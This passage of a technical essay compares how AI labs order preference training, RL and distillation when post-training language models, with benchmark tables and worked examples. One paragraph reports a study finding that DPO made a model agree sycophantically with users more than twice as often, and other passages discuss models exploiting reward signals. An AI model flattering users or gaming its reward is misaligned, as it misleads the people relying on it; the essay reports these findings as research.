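| IFEval | 77.9 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
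| Average of ten | 70.1 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 |

After RL, the model that started from DPO scored 2.2 points higher on average than the one that started from SFT. It led on eight of the ten benchmarks and trailed by half a point or less on the other two. Even before RL, the DPO model scored 0.8 points higher than the SFT model did after RL. Ettinger and colleagues cite these results as the reason Ai2 ran RL on the DPO model.

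The table also shows that RL helped the DPO model less than the SFT model, which fits Meta's view. RL added 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model, so DPO's lead shrank. The difference was larger on the four mathematics and code benchmarks, where RL raised the SFT model's average by about 2 points but lowered the DPO model's by 0.8. Meta says early DPO limits what RL can achieve in these subjects.

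The scores come from single runs, and with 32 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems, chance could change a score by a point or two. But the result is similar for the released 7B model, whose scores are averages over three evaluations. It averaged 76.0 on the same four benchmarks after DPO and 75.3 after RL.

The gains may be missing because DPO restricted exploration, or because the DPO model had already learned most of what RL could teach it. The pass@k results favour the second explanation, since a model with restricted exploration should have had a lower pass@k. The scores of Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, which answers without a reasoning trace and started much lower, also favour it. Its AIME 2025 score was 8.2 after SFT and 23.3 after DPO, and RL then raised it to 57.9, so any limits Ai2's DPO imposed still left room for a gain of almost 35 points.

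A longer RL run also suggests that the model could still explore after DPO. Ai2 first trained its 32B reasoning model for 750 RL steps after DPO and later extended the run to 2,300. The IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Ai2 stopped because it ran out of computing time, and says performance had not yet levelled off. It did not run RL for as long from the 32B SFT checkpoint, so nobody knows whether that model would have kept improving for longer.

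Running DPO early had a different drawback for the Instruct model. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO and then fell to 59.8 during RL, even though 29% of the RL prompts were general chat, with a language model judging the responses. A lab avoids this kind of loss by putting preference training last. Olmo 3 Think 7B kept its gains, rising from 50.6 after DPO to 52.1 after RL, so the loss depends on the model and the data as well as the order of training.

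### Preference pairs from a strong and a weak model

Unlike the usual kind of preference training, Ai2's DPO for Olmo 3 Think compares a larger model's reasoning with a smaller model's. The team had Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B each write a reasoning trace for every prompt, then labelled the larger model's response as preferred without asking any person or model to compare the two. This assumes that the larger model usually reasons better, which is reasonable here because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the benchmarks Ai2 used, while Qwen3 0.6B averaged 35.1.

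This method, delta learning, can improve a model even when the preferred responses are no longer worth imitating. Suppose Olmo checks its answer in 70% of its traces, Qwen3 32B in 60% and Qwen3 0.6B in 10%. SFT on Qwen3 32B's traces would pull Olmo down towards 60%. But if the two Qwen models check independently, 540 of 1,000 preference pairs would have a check only in the preferred trace, from Qwen3 32B, and 40 would have one only in the rejected trace, from Qwen3 0.6B. DPO trains on that difference, so it makes checking more common, even in a model that already checks more often than Qwen3 32B.

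Ai2 found the same contrast in practice. These results are for a development version of the 7B model:

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO, with Qwen3 0.6B's responses as the rejected ones | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training Olmo to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses lowered its average score by 5.8 points, while training it to prefer those responses over worse ones from another Qwen model raised the average by 2.6. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 32B responses were weaker than the examples Olmo had already learned from in SFT. IFEval scores fell with both methods, so the contrast between the two Qwen models was evidently more useful for mathematics and code than for following instructions.

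The size of the contrast mattered in Ai2's other preference data too. For the Instruct model, the team also tried a more conventional method, with GPT-4.1 judging responses from a pool of models. Using a better judge and better models gave no improvement over Ai2's older data, probably because nearly all the responses were good. When the team always included weak models in the pool and rejected the worst response each time, the average score rose from 55.4 to 57.4. Delta learning alone reached 57.6, and combining the two kinds of pairs reached 60.4.

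Delta learning may not work as well elsewhere. In one set of tests in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on preference pairs from one strong model and one weak model improved the average over seven benchmarks by only 0.55%. Using many different model pairs raised the gain to 1.45%. A model trained on one fixed pair may learn habits that happen to distinguish those two models, along with whatever makes one of them better.

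Some of those habits can be undesirable, such as agreeing with a user when the model should not. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B version of Olmo 3 did this more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high through reasoning RL. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more of this behaviour than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. A checker for mathematics or code provides little training signal against such a habit, so a lab that trains preferences early may need another way to find and correct it.

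### How far the two claims conflict

Meta says that DPO before RL can restrict exploration, while Ai2 found that one kind of DPO improved the starting point for RL. Both can be true because Meta used DPO to improve response quality, whereas Ai2 chose its pairs to teach reasoning. Training a model to prefer well-written answers could remove useful methods without adding any reasoning ability, which would leave fewer useful methods for RL to reinforce.

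Ai2 also tuned the amount of preference training, trying several learning rates and dataset sizes and keeping the checkpoint that scored best. It had found that scores on AlpacaEval and a logic-puzzle benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME scores kept improving with more. For Instruct, it limited how much longer a preferred chat answer could be than the rejected one, which left more room for useful content in the RL stage. Meta does not say how much DPO it had used before RL when it noticed a problem, or whether it tried less.

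The labs' SFT practices differ more. Meta removed at least half of its SFT examples to protect exploration, while Ai2 trained its 7B reasoning model on about 2.3 million. Ai2's comparison used the same heavy SFT in every run, so it did not test whether less SFT would have helped. Maverick is also much larger, with 400 billion parameters compared with 7 billion in the model Ai2 tested, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

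Ai2's results rule out the claim that preference training before RL always makes the final model worse. They do not show that DPO works better before RL than after it, because Ai2 compared its order only with leaving DPO out and did not test running DPO last. In the 7B experiment, DPO added 2.6 points to the SFT model. If it added as much to the model that went straight from SFT to RL, Meta's order would score 74.5, compared with 74.1 for Ai2's, a difference too small to judge from single runs. Ai2 has released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for Olmo 3, so another lab could run the missing comparison.

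## Nemotron-Cascade 1 and 2: one team that changed the order

Unlike Ai2, NVIDIA has published recipes with preference training in two different positions, and it also tried reversing some of the stages. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3 base models through SFT and then five RL stages: preference training, instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. Three months later, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put instruction following first and moved preference training to the middle. All twelve people who wrote the first report also helped write the second, so they knew how the earlier order had worked when they changed it.

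NVIDIA trains on one domain at a time largely for engineering reasons. A program can check a mathematical answer almost at once, but checking one batch of generated code took 1,172 seconds, or 416 after NVIDIA reorganised the process. In a mixed batch, the quick checks would have to wait for the slow ones. Separate stages also let the engineers choose a response limit and a learning rate for each domain. The December recipe trains general skills first so that they do not overwrite specialised ones.

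### Shorter responses before harder problems

Wang and colleagues put preference training first because it makes responses less verbose and repetitive, which helps the model finish its reasoning within a length limit. Small and medium-sized models tend to write too much after SFT. On AIME, 15% to 20% of their responses were still unfinished at 32,000 tokens. An unfinished response counts as wrong because it has no final answer.

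Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems it finishes. If it leaves 15% of its responses unfinished, its accuracy is 68%. Cutting the unfinished share to 5% raises accuracy to 76% without making the model better at mathematics. NVIDIA's benchmark runs allowed 64,000 tokens, so they cut off fewer responses than in this example, but the scores still do not separate better reasoning from more frequent finishing.

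The preference stage discourages long responses without an explicit penalty for length. NVIDIA normally gives the reward model the prompt and the final answer, but not the reasoning trace. If the model being trained reaches the 12,000-token response limit while still reasoning, there is no final answer to extract, so NVIDIA gives the reward model the whole unfinished text. The reward model wasn't trained on unfinished traces and usually gives them a low score.

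GRPO strongly penalizes a response that scores low in a group of better ones. For example, if six of eight responses finish and score 2, while two reach the length limit and score −2, the finished ones get an advantage of +0.58 and the unfinished ones −1.73. Training then makes every token of the unfinished responses less likely.

The 12,000-token limit probably does little harm here because few chat prompts need that much reasoning. By contrast, when NVIDIA began the mathematics stage with a limit of 24,000 tokens, 30% to 50% of responses were unfinished. NVIDIA left these out of the update because scoring them all zero would have penalised long reasoning on the hardest problems. Even so, the unfinished share fell to around 15% after about 100 steps. A mathematics stage can therefore reduce verbosity too, which weakens the case for running preference training first. But its rollouts are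 much longer, so preference training can probably remove the waste with less compute.

NVIDIA first tried the opposite order, training on mathematics and code before preferences and instruction following. It later found that mathematics RL needed far fewer steps when it started from a preference-trained model. This early study is close to a direct test of the order, but Wang and colleagues give no scores for it and do not say whether the two orders used equal compute. The reduction in steps is still useful to a lab that plans to run preference training anyway.

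The order of training may affect how quickly a model learns mathematics more than how much it learns. During development, NVIDIA applied the same mathematics training recipe to five 8B checkpoints, and all of them reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps. Wang and colleagues do not say whether all five had already undergone preference training.

### What the later stages kept

These scores are for the 8-billion-parameter thinking model, which always writes a reasoning trace. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software.

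| Benchmark | SFT | Preferences | Instruction following | Mathematics | Code | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |

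The preference stage raised LiveCodeBench scores by 10.6 points, even though it used no mathematics or competitive programming prompts. The code stage, with 9,800 programming problems, added only 2.9 points, but later points were harder to gain because the models already solved nearly all the easy problems.

Token counts for a second 8B model, which can answer with or without a trace, partly support the verbosity explanation. Preference training sharply shortened its traces on LiveCodeBench and improved accuracy at every level of difficulty. Instruction-following RL then shortened them by another 20%, and accuracy fell slightly. Math and code RL made the traces longer again and improved accuracy on harder problems. Shorter traces therefore helped only while the model was cutting wasted text.

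The gain in mathematics did not last as well. By the time mathematics RL began, the thinking model's AIME 2025 score was only 0.7 points above its score after SFT. NVIDIA also tried starting mathematics RL directly from the preference-trained checkpoint and got very similar results, so starting from the higher score apparently made little difference. For the 14B model, preference training raised LiveCodeBench by 9.2 points but AIME 2025 by only 0.7, which could be chance.

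Chat quality lasted better. The 8B thinking model kept 14.1 of the 18.2 points it had gained on ArenaHard, and most of the loss came during instruction following and mathematics. Part of the reason may be that the instruction-following stage also used the preference reward model. In early experiments, NVIDIA rewarded only obedience to explicit constraints and found that chat quality fell. A badly written summary could earn the full reward simply by staying under 300 words. For thinking models, the engineers therefore changed the reward to

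$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat r_i) & \text{if response } i \text{ meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's score, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group. A response that meets the constraints earns 1.5 if its quality is average, 1.73 if it is one standard deviation better and 1.27 if it is one worse. Every response that meets the constraints therefore beats every response that does not, which Zyphra's similar rule does not guarantee.

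The main drawback of the December order was a drop in the IFEval score, which fell by 20.8 points during preference training, then rose by 37.8 during instruction-following training. Wang and colleagues suggest that it fell because the preference prompts resemble those in IFEval, and because the reward model gives higher scores for qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. The model could recover because instruction-following training came afterwards, and its score stayed high to the end.

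### Prompts the reward model could not judge

NVIDIA trained its reward model on 82,000 comparisons. More than half came from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, which Zyphra also used. For the rest, a weaker language model answered the original prompt, while a stronger one answered a slightly altered version. The stronger model's response was fluent but off-topic, so these pairs trained the reward model not to favor a response just because it was well written.

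Training often became unstable and sometimes collapsed when the preference stage included prompts unlike those in the comparison data, so NVIDIA used only prompts from that data. Unfamiliar prompts can evidently destabilize training even before long training has produced unfamiliar responses.

NVIDIA also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, because those answers could be scored more reliably with checkers in later stages. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. That is less than one of the exam's 30 problems, so the result alone is weak evidence. However, little is lost by removing the prompts when the same skill can be trained later with a checker.

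The size of the reward model also mattered. NVIDIA compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters while training an older 7B model. The 7B model raised its reward by writing longer responses when trained with the smallest reward model, but response lengths stayed much more stable with the largest, and AIME 2025 accuracy was about 3% higher. The verbosity argument therefore depends on the reward model, because one that favours length would make responses more verbose before mathematics RL began.

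A weak reward model also required more safeguards to keep training stable. With the 7B reward model and a KL penalty, training remained stable for 350 steps. NVIDIA extended this to 950 by weighting each response equally in the loss and squeezing the rewards between −1 and 1. The 72B reward model needed none of these safeguards. The final recipe ran preference training for about 800 steps without a KL penalty, compared with DeepSeek's 400. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger reward models allow longer training, although the two labs' steps and models are not directly comparable.

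### Preferences in the middle

The March model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. After SFT, it trains for about 180 steps on instruction following and about 70 on a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output. On-policy distillation then restores abilities that these stages may have weakened. Preference training follows for about 30 steps. The last three stages cover long-document questions, competitive programming and software engineering.

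The preference stage itself changed considerably:

| Setting | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | First of five RL stages | After instruction following, multi-domain RL and distillation |
| Steps | About 800 | About 30 |
| Reward model | 72B, gives each response a score | 235B, reasons about two responses, then scores and ranks them |
| Rollouts per prompt | 8 | 16 |
| Response limit | 12,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
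| KL penalty coefficient | 0 | 0.03 |

Both recipes used 128 prompts per step, so preference training fell from about 102,000 prompts to about 3,800, counting repeats. But it influenced the model outside those 30 steps too, because one of the teachers in the distillation stage had been through preference training, starting directly from the SFT checkpoint. The model therefore learned from human preferences indirectly during distillation and then directly in the next stage.

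The new recipe has no separate stage for mathematics RL, so early preference training can no longer give that stage a better start, which was one of the main benefits claimed for it. Yang and colleagues found the SFT checkpoint strong enough to use as the mathematics teacher in distillation. Preference training still comes before code RL, so some reasoning training follows it.

The two papers also treat verbosity differently. The December paper gives shorter traces as a reason to begin with preference training. In the March paper, Yang and colleagues list shorter traces among the effects of RL that can harm performance in mathematics and that distillation needs to repair. They still discourage unnecessary length during preference training, but with an explicit bonus for responses that are both concise and good.

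### Why instruction following moved first

In December, the team also tried training instruction following before preferences on the model that can turn its reasoning trace off. Nemotron-Cascade 1 reports "much worse results" but gives no scores. By March, the team had adopted that order for a different model. Nemotron-Cascade 2 states that the best order "is not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves.

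Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Instruction-following RL can damage chat quality, but the new preference stage barely affects instruction following. An early instruction-following stage also produces a strong teacher for the later distillation.

The first reason suggests a rule that fits both recipes. The more damaging stage should go first, so that the other can repair the damage. In December, preference training lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points, while instruction-following training lowered the ArenaHard score by only 3.6, so preference training belonged first. Once preference training did less damage, instruction-following training became the better first stage.

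NVIDIA attributes the change in the model's behaviour to better SFT data and to larger, more complex RL tasks. The new reward model may also have helped. It is a Qwen3 reasoning model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them, so it can potentially detect that a 300-word answer breaks a 200-word limit. Wang and colleagues suggested in December that a large reward model of this kind might reduce the conflict with strict instructions.

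Writing out the comparison may matter as much as the choice of model. In the December tests, NVIDIA adapted Qwen3-14B to output a score directly. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, it reached 46.4% in thinking mode and 91.7% with thinking turned off. An older Qwen2.5 model of the same size reached 93.2%.

With the new order, Yang and colleagues report 83.1% on IFBench after instruction-following RL and 82.9% for the finished model, so the later preference stage seems to have done little harm. But NVIDIA also cut preference training from 800 steps to 30 and added a KL penalty. Either change could explain why instruction following barely declined, even with the old reward model.

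NVIDIA also changed how it used reasoning traces in preference training. In December, the switchable model learned best when half of each preference batch was with traces and half without. In March, mixing the two modes improved some scores slightly but damaged instruction following so much that the model could not fully recover, so NVIDIA ran preference training only with traces. A training choice that works for one model can evidently fail for the next, and the same may be true of the order of training stages.

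NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano starts from the same pretrained model as Nemotron-Cascade 2 but runs preference training after reasoning RL. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores higher on both LiveCodeBench v6 (87.2 vs. 68.3) and ArenaHard v2 (83.5 vs. 67.7). The recipes also differ in their SFT data and RL tasks, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 adds distillation, so these gaps do not show that its training order is better.

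### Controlled tests of RL order

Three experiments from 2026 change the order of RL domains while keeping the starting model and training data the same. They reorder reasoning or other skills but do not move a preference stage, so they can show how much order matters in RL, but not where preference training belongs.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, with 5,000 problems from each domain. They tried all six possible orders and also trained on the three domains together:

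| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Logic → mathematics → science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics → logic → science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics → science → logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic → science → mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science → logic → mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
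| Science → mathematics → logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

The best order beat the worst by 13 points. (The paper gives the best average as 70.0, but the three scores average 69.3.) All three orders with mathematics before science beat all three with science first. The same was true in a second set of runs that replaced logic with another kind of puzzle, though the gap between the best and worst orders was only 5.7 points.

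Training on a domain last did not always improve the model's results in it. In the worst order, logic came last, and the model solved only 63.8% of the logic problems, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. Earlier training had made the model worse at learning logic, as Meta feared early DPO would restrict later RL. The experiment does not show why. It also started from a base model without SFT, so order might matter less in a normal recipe, where the model has already seen examples from every domain.

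Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, tested a rule close to the one that fits NVIDIA's two recipes. At Microsoft Research, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six negotiation and scheduling tasks. To choose the order, they trained a separate copy on each task and measured how its performance on the others changed. Training on scheduling did the most damage, lowering the score on job negotiations from 0.48 to 0.31, so they put scheduling first. They put job negotiations last because training on other tasks easily weakened that skill.

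Their planned order reached an average score of 0.627 out of 1, compared with 0.584 for a random order and 0.562 for an order designed to do the opposite of the plan. All three started from the same checkpoint and had the same training budget for each task. Repeated evaluations varied by only about 0.01, but that doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ. Later training also improved some earlier skills. In the planned order, the scheduling score rose from 0.62 to 0.76 during the next two stages, without any more scheduling practice.

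A lab could use the same method to decide when to do preference training. It would train one copy of its SFT model on preferences and another on reasoning, then measure how much each copy lost on the other skill. NVIDIA's scores after each stage provide some of this information, but each later stage started from a model that earlier stages had already changed.

*Jais 3* tests whether to separate the domains at all. The developers trained two copies of their 3.7-billion-parameter model on the same five skills, with nearly equal exposure to each skill and 800 updates in total. One copy trained on all five skills in every batch, while the other trained on them one at a time: instruction following, adding Arabic vowel marks, Arabic grammatical analysis, mathematics and code.

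| Benchmark, with high reasoning effort | Before RL | Change with mixed training | Change with one skill at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3 | −0.1 | −10.3 |
| MATH-500 | 93.3 | +4.5 | −6.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.9 | +25.4 | +6.7 |
| IFEval | 84.7 | +7.9 | +6.0 |
| Arabic grammatical analysis | 64.6 | +10.2 | +9.9 |

The two methods taught grammar equally well, but the sequence was much worse for mathematics. Most of the drop in school mathematics came during the first 120 updates of instruction following, when GSM8K fell by 13 points. The mathematics stage later recovered only 1.5 points. The model may not have lost the underlying ability, since its AIME score rose. It could have started reasoning for too long on easy problems or giving its answers in the wrong format.

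NVIDIA's March recipe also begins with instruction following, but soon afterwards its distillation stage uses the SFT checkpoint to restore mathematics performance. The Jais sequence had no step to do this. Its developers suggest that mixed training may have avoided the damage because it rewarded mathematics and code from the first update. But they trained each copy only once and tested the mixed-training copy only at the end, so it may instead have got worse early and then recovered.

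## DeepSeek-V3.2, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4: one mixed stage or parallel specialists

A lab can also avoid choosing an order. It can mix mathematics and chat prompts in the same batch, or train a specialist for each skill and merge them afterwards. DeepSeek did both for V3.2 in December 2025, then dropped the mixed stage for V4 in April 2026. Xiaomi had already used a merge as the last stage of training MiMo-V2-Flash.

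### Checkers and rubrics in one batch

The recipe in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) starts with specialist models for mathematics, programming, logic, three kinds of agent work, writing and general questions. Each specialist is trained from the same pretrained checkpoint with large-scale RL. The specialists then generate the training examples for the final model. DeepSeek says that a model trained on these examples scored only marginally below the specialists, and that further RL closed the gap.

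That further RL is a single GRPO stage lasting thousands of steps, with reasoning, agent and human-alignment prompts mixed together. Rules provide the reward for reasoning and agent tasks. For general prompts, a generative reward model (a language model acting as a judge) grades each response against a rubric specific to that prompt. DeepSeek says it chose a single stage to balance the domains and avoid the forgetting common in multi-stage training. Like permanent replay, mixing the prompts keeps every domain in training, which protects against forgetting but slows learning in each domain.

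GRPO subtracts each group's mean, so the two kinds of reward need no common zero, but their spread still matters. R1's formula evened out the spread by dividing by the standard deviation, and V3.2's formula leaves that step out. Some invented scores for groups of four rollouts show the difference:

| Prompt and reward | Rewards | Minus the mean (V3.2) | Also divided by standard deviation (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
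| Mathematics, checker | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Chat, rubric marked out of 1 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | +0.1, 0, 0, −0.1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Chat, rubric marked out of 10 | 7, 6, 6, 5 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

With the V3.2 formula, the best mathematics rollout counts 7.5 times as much as the best chat rollout if the rubric is scored out of 1, but less than the best chat rollout if it is scored out of 10. The rubric's range therefore affects how much chat matters in the mixture. DeepSeek describes no other step that puts the rewards on one scale. Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, because it turns a difference of 0.01 between two nearly identical answers into a large advantage.

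A mixed stage can still use different settings for different domains. DeepSeek found that the best strength of the KL penalty varies by domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. But a mixed stage exposes the model to a judge's scores for much longer than R1's 400 preference steps. A rubric written for one prompt may be harder to exploit than a general preference score, though DeepSeek does not plot reward against quality to show this.

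DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, with RL on reasoning data alone. Comparing it with V3.2 doesn't isolate how much mixed training hurts reasoning, because DeepSeek also relaxed the variant's length penalty and added data for mathematical proofs.

### MiMo-V2-Flash and the token-level signal

Xiaomi trains specialists to avoid what the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. The model has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token. After SFT, Xiaomi uses RL to train separate teachers for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation then merges them into one student. The mathematics teacher can get worse at unrelated tasks, such as writing a friendly letter, without harming the student, because it never scores the student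 on those tasks.

The student answers each prompt itself, and the teacher for that prompt's domain scores every token as in GLM-5's distillation, by the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. Suppose a student adding the primes below 20 has written "2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17". If it now writes an equals sign, it leaves out 19 and gets 58. The student gives the equals sign a probability of 0.25 and the mathematics teacher gives it 0.02, so the advantage is

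$$\log 0.02 - \log 0.25 = -3.91 + 1.39 = -2.53$$

A second plausible choice, another plus sign, has probability 0.75 under the student and 0.98 under the teacher, so it would receive +0.27. The penalty falls on the token where the mistake happens. In the earlier GRPO example, the wrong total of 58 gave every token in the rollout the same penalty of 0.58, including the seven correct primes.

By default, Xiaomi adds an outcome reward to this signal:

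$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha\, \hat A_{\text{outcome}}$$

The second term can come from GRPO. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.5, the wrong total would lower the advantage of the equals sign from −2.53 to −2.82. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), which describes the same formula in the later MiMo-V2.5, says the extra term is meant to let the student improve beyond its teacher.

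The merge worked well in most areas where a specialist had something to teach:

| Benchmark | Student before merge | Best teacher | Student after merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL) | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL) | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL) | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
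| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

Xiaomi says the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but its scores support this for eight of twelve benchmarks. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap with its teacher.

The two chat scores matter most for preference training. On both, the best available teacher was the student itself, so no specialist had become better at chat than the student already was. Xiaomi uses rubrics to reward helpfulness and safety during RL, but these results don't show whether merging preserves the gains of a strong preference specialist. The creative writing score still fell by 3.9 points, so merging can damage a skill, much as a late training stage can.

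### What DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra changed

For V4, DeepSeek kept most of the V3.2 pipeline but replaced the whole mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) justifies the change by saying that mixed RL and weight averaging often degrade performance, and that distillation largely avoids this. Four months earlier, DeepSeek had recommended mixed RL to prevent forgetting. Both claims can be true, since mixed RL may work better than training in sequential stages but worse than distilling from several teachers. However, DeepSeek has published no scores that compare the two methods on V4.

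DeepSeek also changed the training signal. Xiaomi's formula uses only the token the student wrote, which makes the signal noisy. In the prime example, it pushes the student towards the plus sign whichever token the student writes, but about 28 times as strongly when that token is the equals sign. DeepSeek instead compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which here gives a KL divergence of 0.43 in both cases. DeepSeek says the single-token estimate, which takes less compute, often made training unstable.

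Evidence from a smaller model is less clear. *MOPD* (2026) compares the one-token signal with one that covers the teacher's most likely tokens, using Qwen3-30B-A3B as the student. The two signals scored within about two points of each other when the specialists shared the student's origin. The choice of teacher mattered far more, as replacing the mathematics specialist with the stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B made training unstable, and the several-token version collapsed around step 18. This is a good reason to branch specialists from a shared checkpoint, although Alibaba earlier distilled a larger Qwen3 model successfully, which suggests that a different teacher can also work.

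V4's preference training happens inside the specialists, and DeepSeek no longer uses a conventional reward model that outputs a single score. For tasks that a program cannot check, the model being trained also judges responses against rubrics, and RL improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and needs few human annotations. A new risk is that the model, which grades responses like its own, could come to reward its own habits.

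For Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026, NVIDIA instead kept a mixed RL stage and added the merge after it. The mixed stage covers about fifteen areas, from mathematics and chat to office work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that each new area leaves fewer examples of the others in a batch. If the stated batch size of 8,192 counts rollouts, with 16 for each prompt, an even split would leave about 34 prompts per area. NVIDIA therefore trains more than ten specialists to improve performance in each area further.

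It then merges them in two rounds. Some second-round teachers start from the student that the first round produced, while others are reused from the first round. The student from the mixed RL stage also serves as its own teacher in areas with no specialist, which discourages it from drifting in those areas. NVIDIA trained the search teacher with only SFT and no RL.

### Fifty-two steps or 160

The clearest comparison of distillation with preference RL comes from the Nemotron-Cascade 2 report. Yang and colleagues started both from the same checkpoint and measured chat quality on ArenaHard v2:

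| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Preference RL | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Preference RL | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation scored higher than preference training on hard prompts and almost the same on creative writing, in about a third of the steps. Each step may also have used less compute. NVIDIA's usual distillation step uses 512 responses, while a preference step in its final recipe uses 2,048 and has a judge compare every pair of responses to the same prompt. If the comparison used these settings, the 52 distillation steps needed about 27,000 responses and the 160 preference steps about 328,000.

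But the 52 steps leave out the chat teacher's own preference RL. If that RL had taken 160 steps, the whole route would have taken 212 and been slower than training the student directly. Using the same teacher for two students would lower the average to 132 steps per student. Distillation is therefore a fast way to copy a preference-trained model once one exists.

This objection is weaker for the same report's mathematics comparison, because the teacher was the SFT checkpoint that NVIDIA already had. GRPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 91.0 in 25 steps, and distillation reached 92.0 within 30 steps, though a one-point difference could be chance.

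### The costs of a merge

Parallel training lets separate teams work at once and, as Xiaomi points out, lets a lab add a teacher without rebuilding the whole pipeline. However, the lab must train many models and keep them available to score the student. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. Each response goes to only one teacher, so the computation for scoring does not grow with the number of teachers, but the developers still had to place and manage all twelve.

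Comparing probabilities across the whole vocabulary takes more resources. DeepSeek keeps teacher weights in central storage and loads them when needed. It also saves each teacher's last internal state instead of its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. For a teacher the size of V4-Pro, that state contains 7,168 numbers for each token of text, about an eighteenth as many as the full set of probabilities.

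Conflicts between domains do not disappear either. Somebody has to decide how many prompts each domain gets, and *Nash-MOPD* (2026) shows that this choice can affect how closely the student matches each teacher. It tested three schedules, each starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter student and using the same teachers for 200 steps. A different schedule brought the student closest to each of the mathematics, code and instruction-following teachers.

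The length of the merge is also a compromise. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that benchmarks improve at different speeds during distillation, and that some peak within a few steps and then decline. In the second stage of the merge, NVIDIA limits the penalty on any token to about 0.22. Under that limit, the equals sign in the prime example, which has an advantage of −2.53, would count for less than a tenth as much.

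Sending each response to one teacher can also hide a conflict between good reasoning and good writing. Explaining to a child why the primes below 20 add up to 77 requires both. A mathematics teacher may push the student toward terse notation and a chat teacher toward a friendly explanation, but the student learns from only one of them. DeepSeek-V4's formula gives each teacher a weight, so it could in principle combine them, although DeepSeek describes the student as learning from whichever expert is relevant to the task.

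### Where the question of order returns

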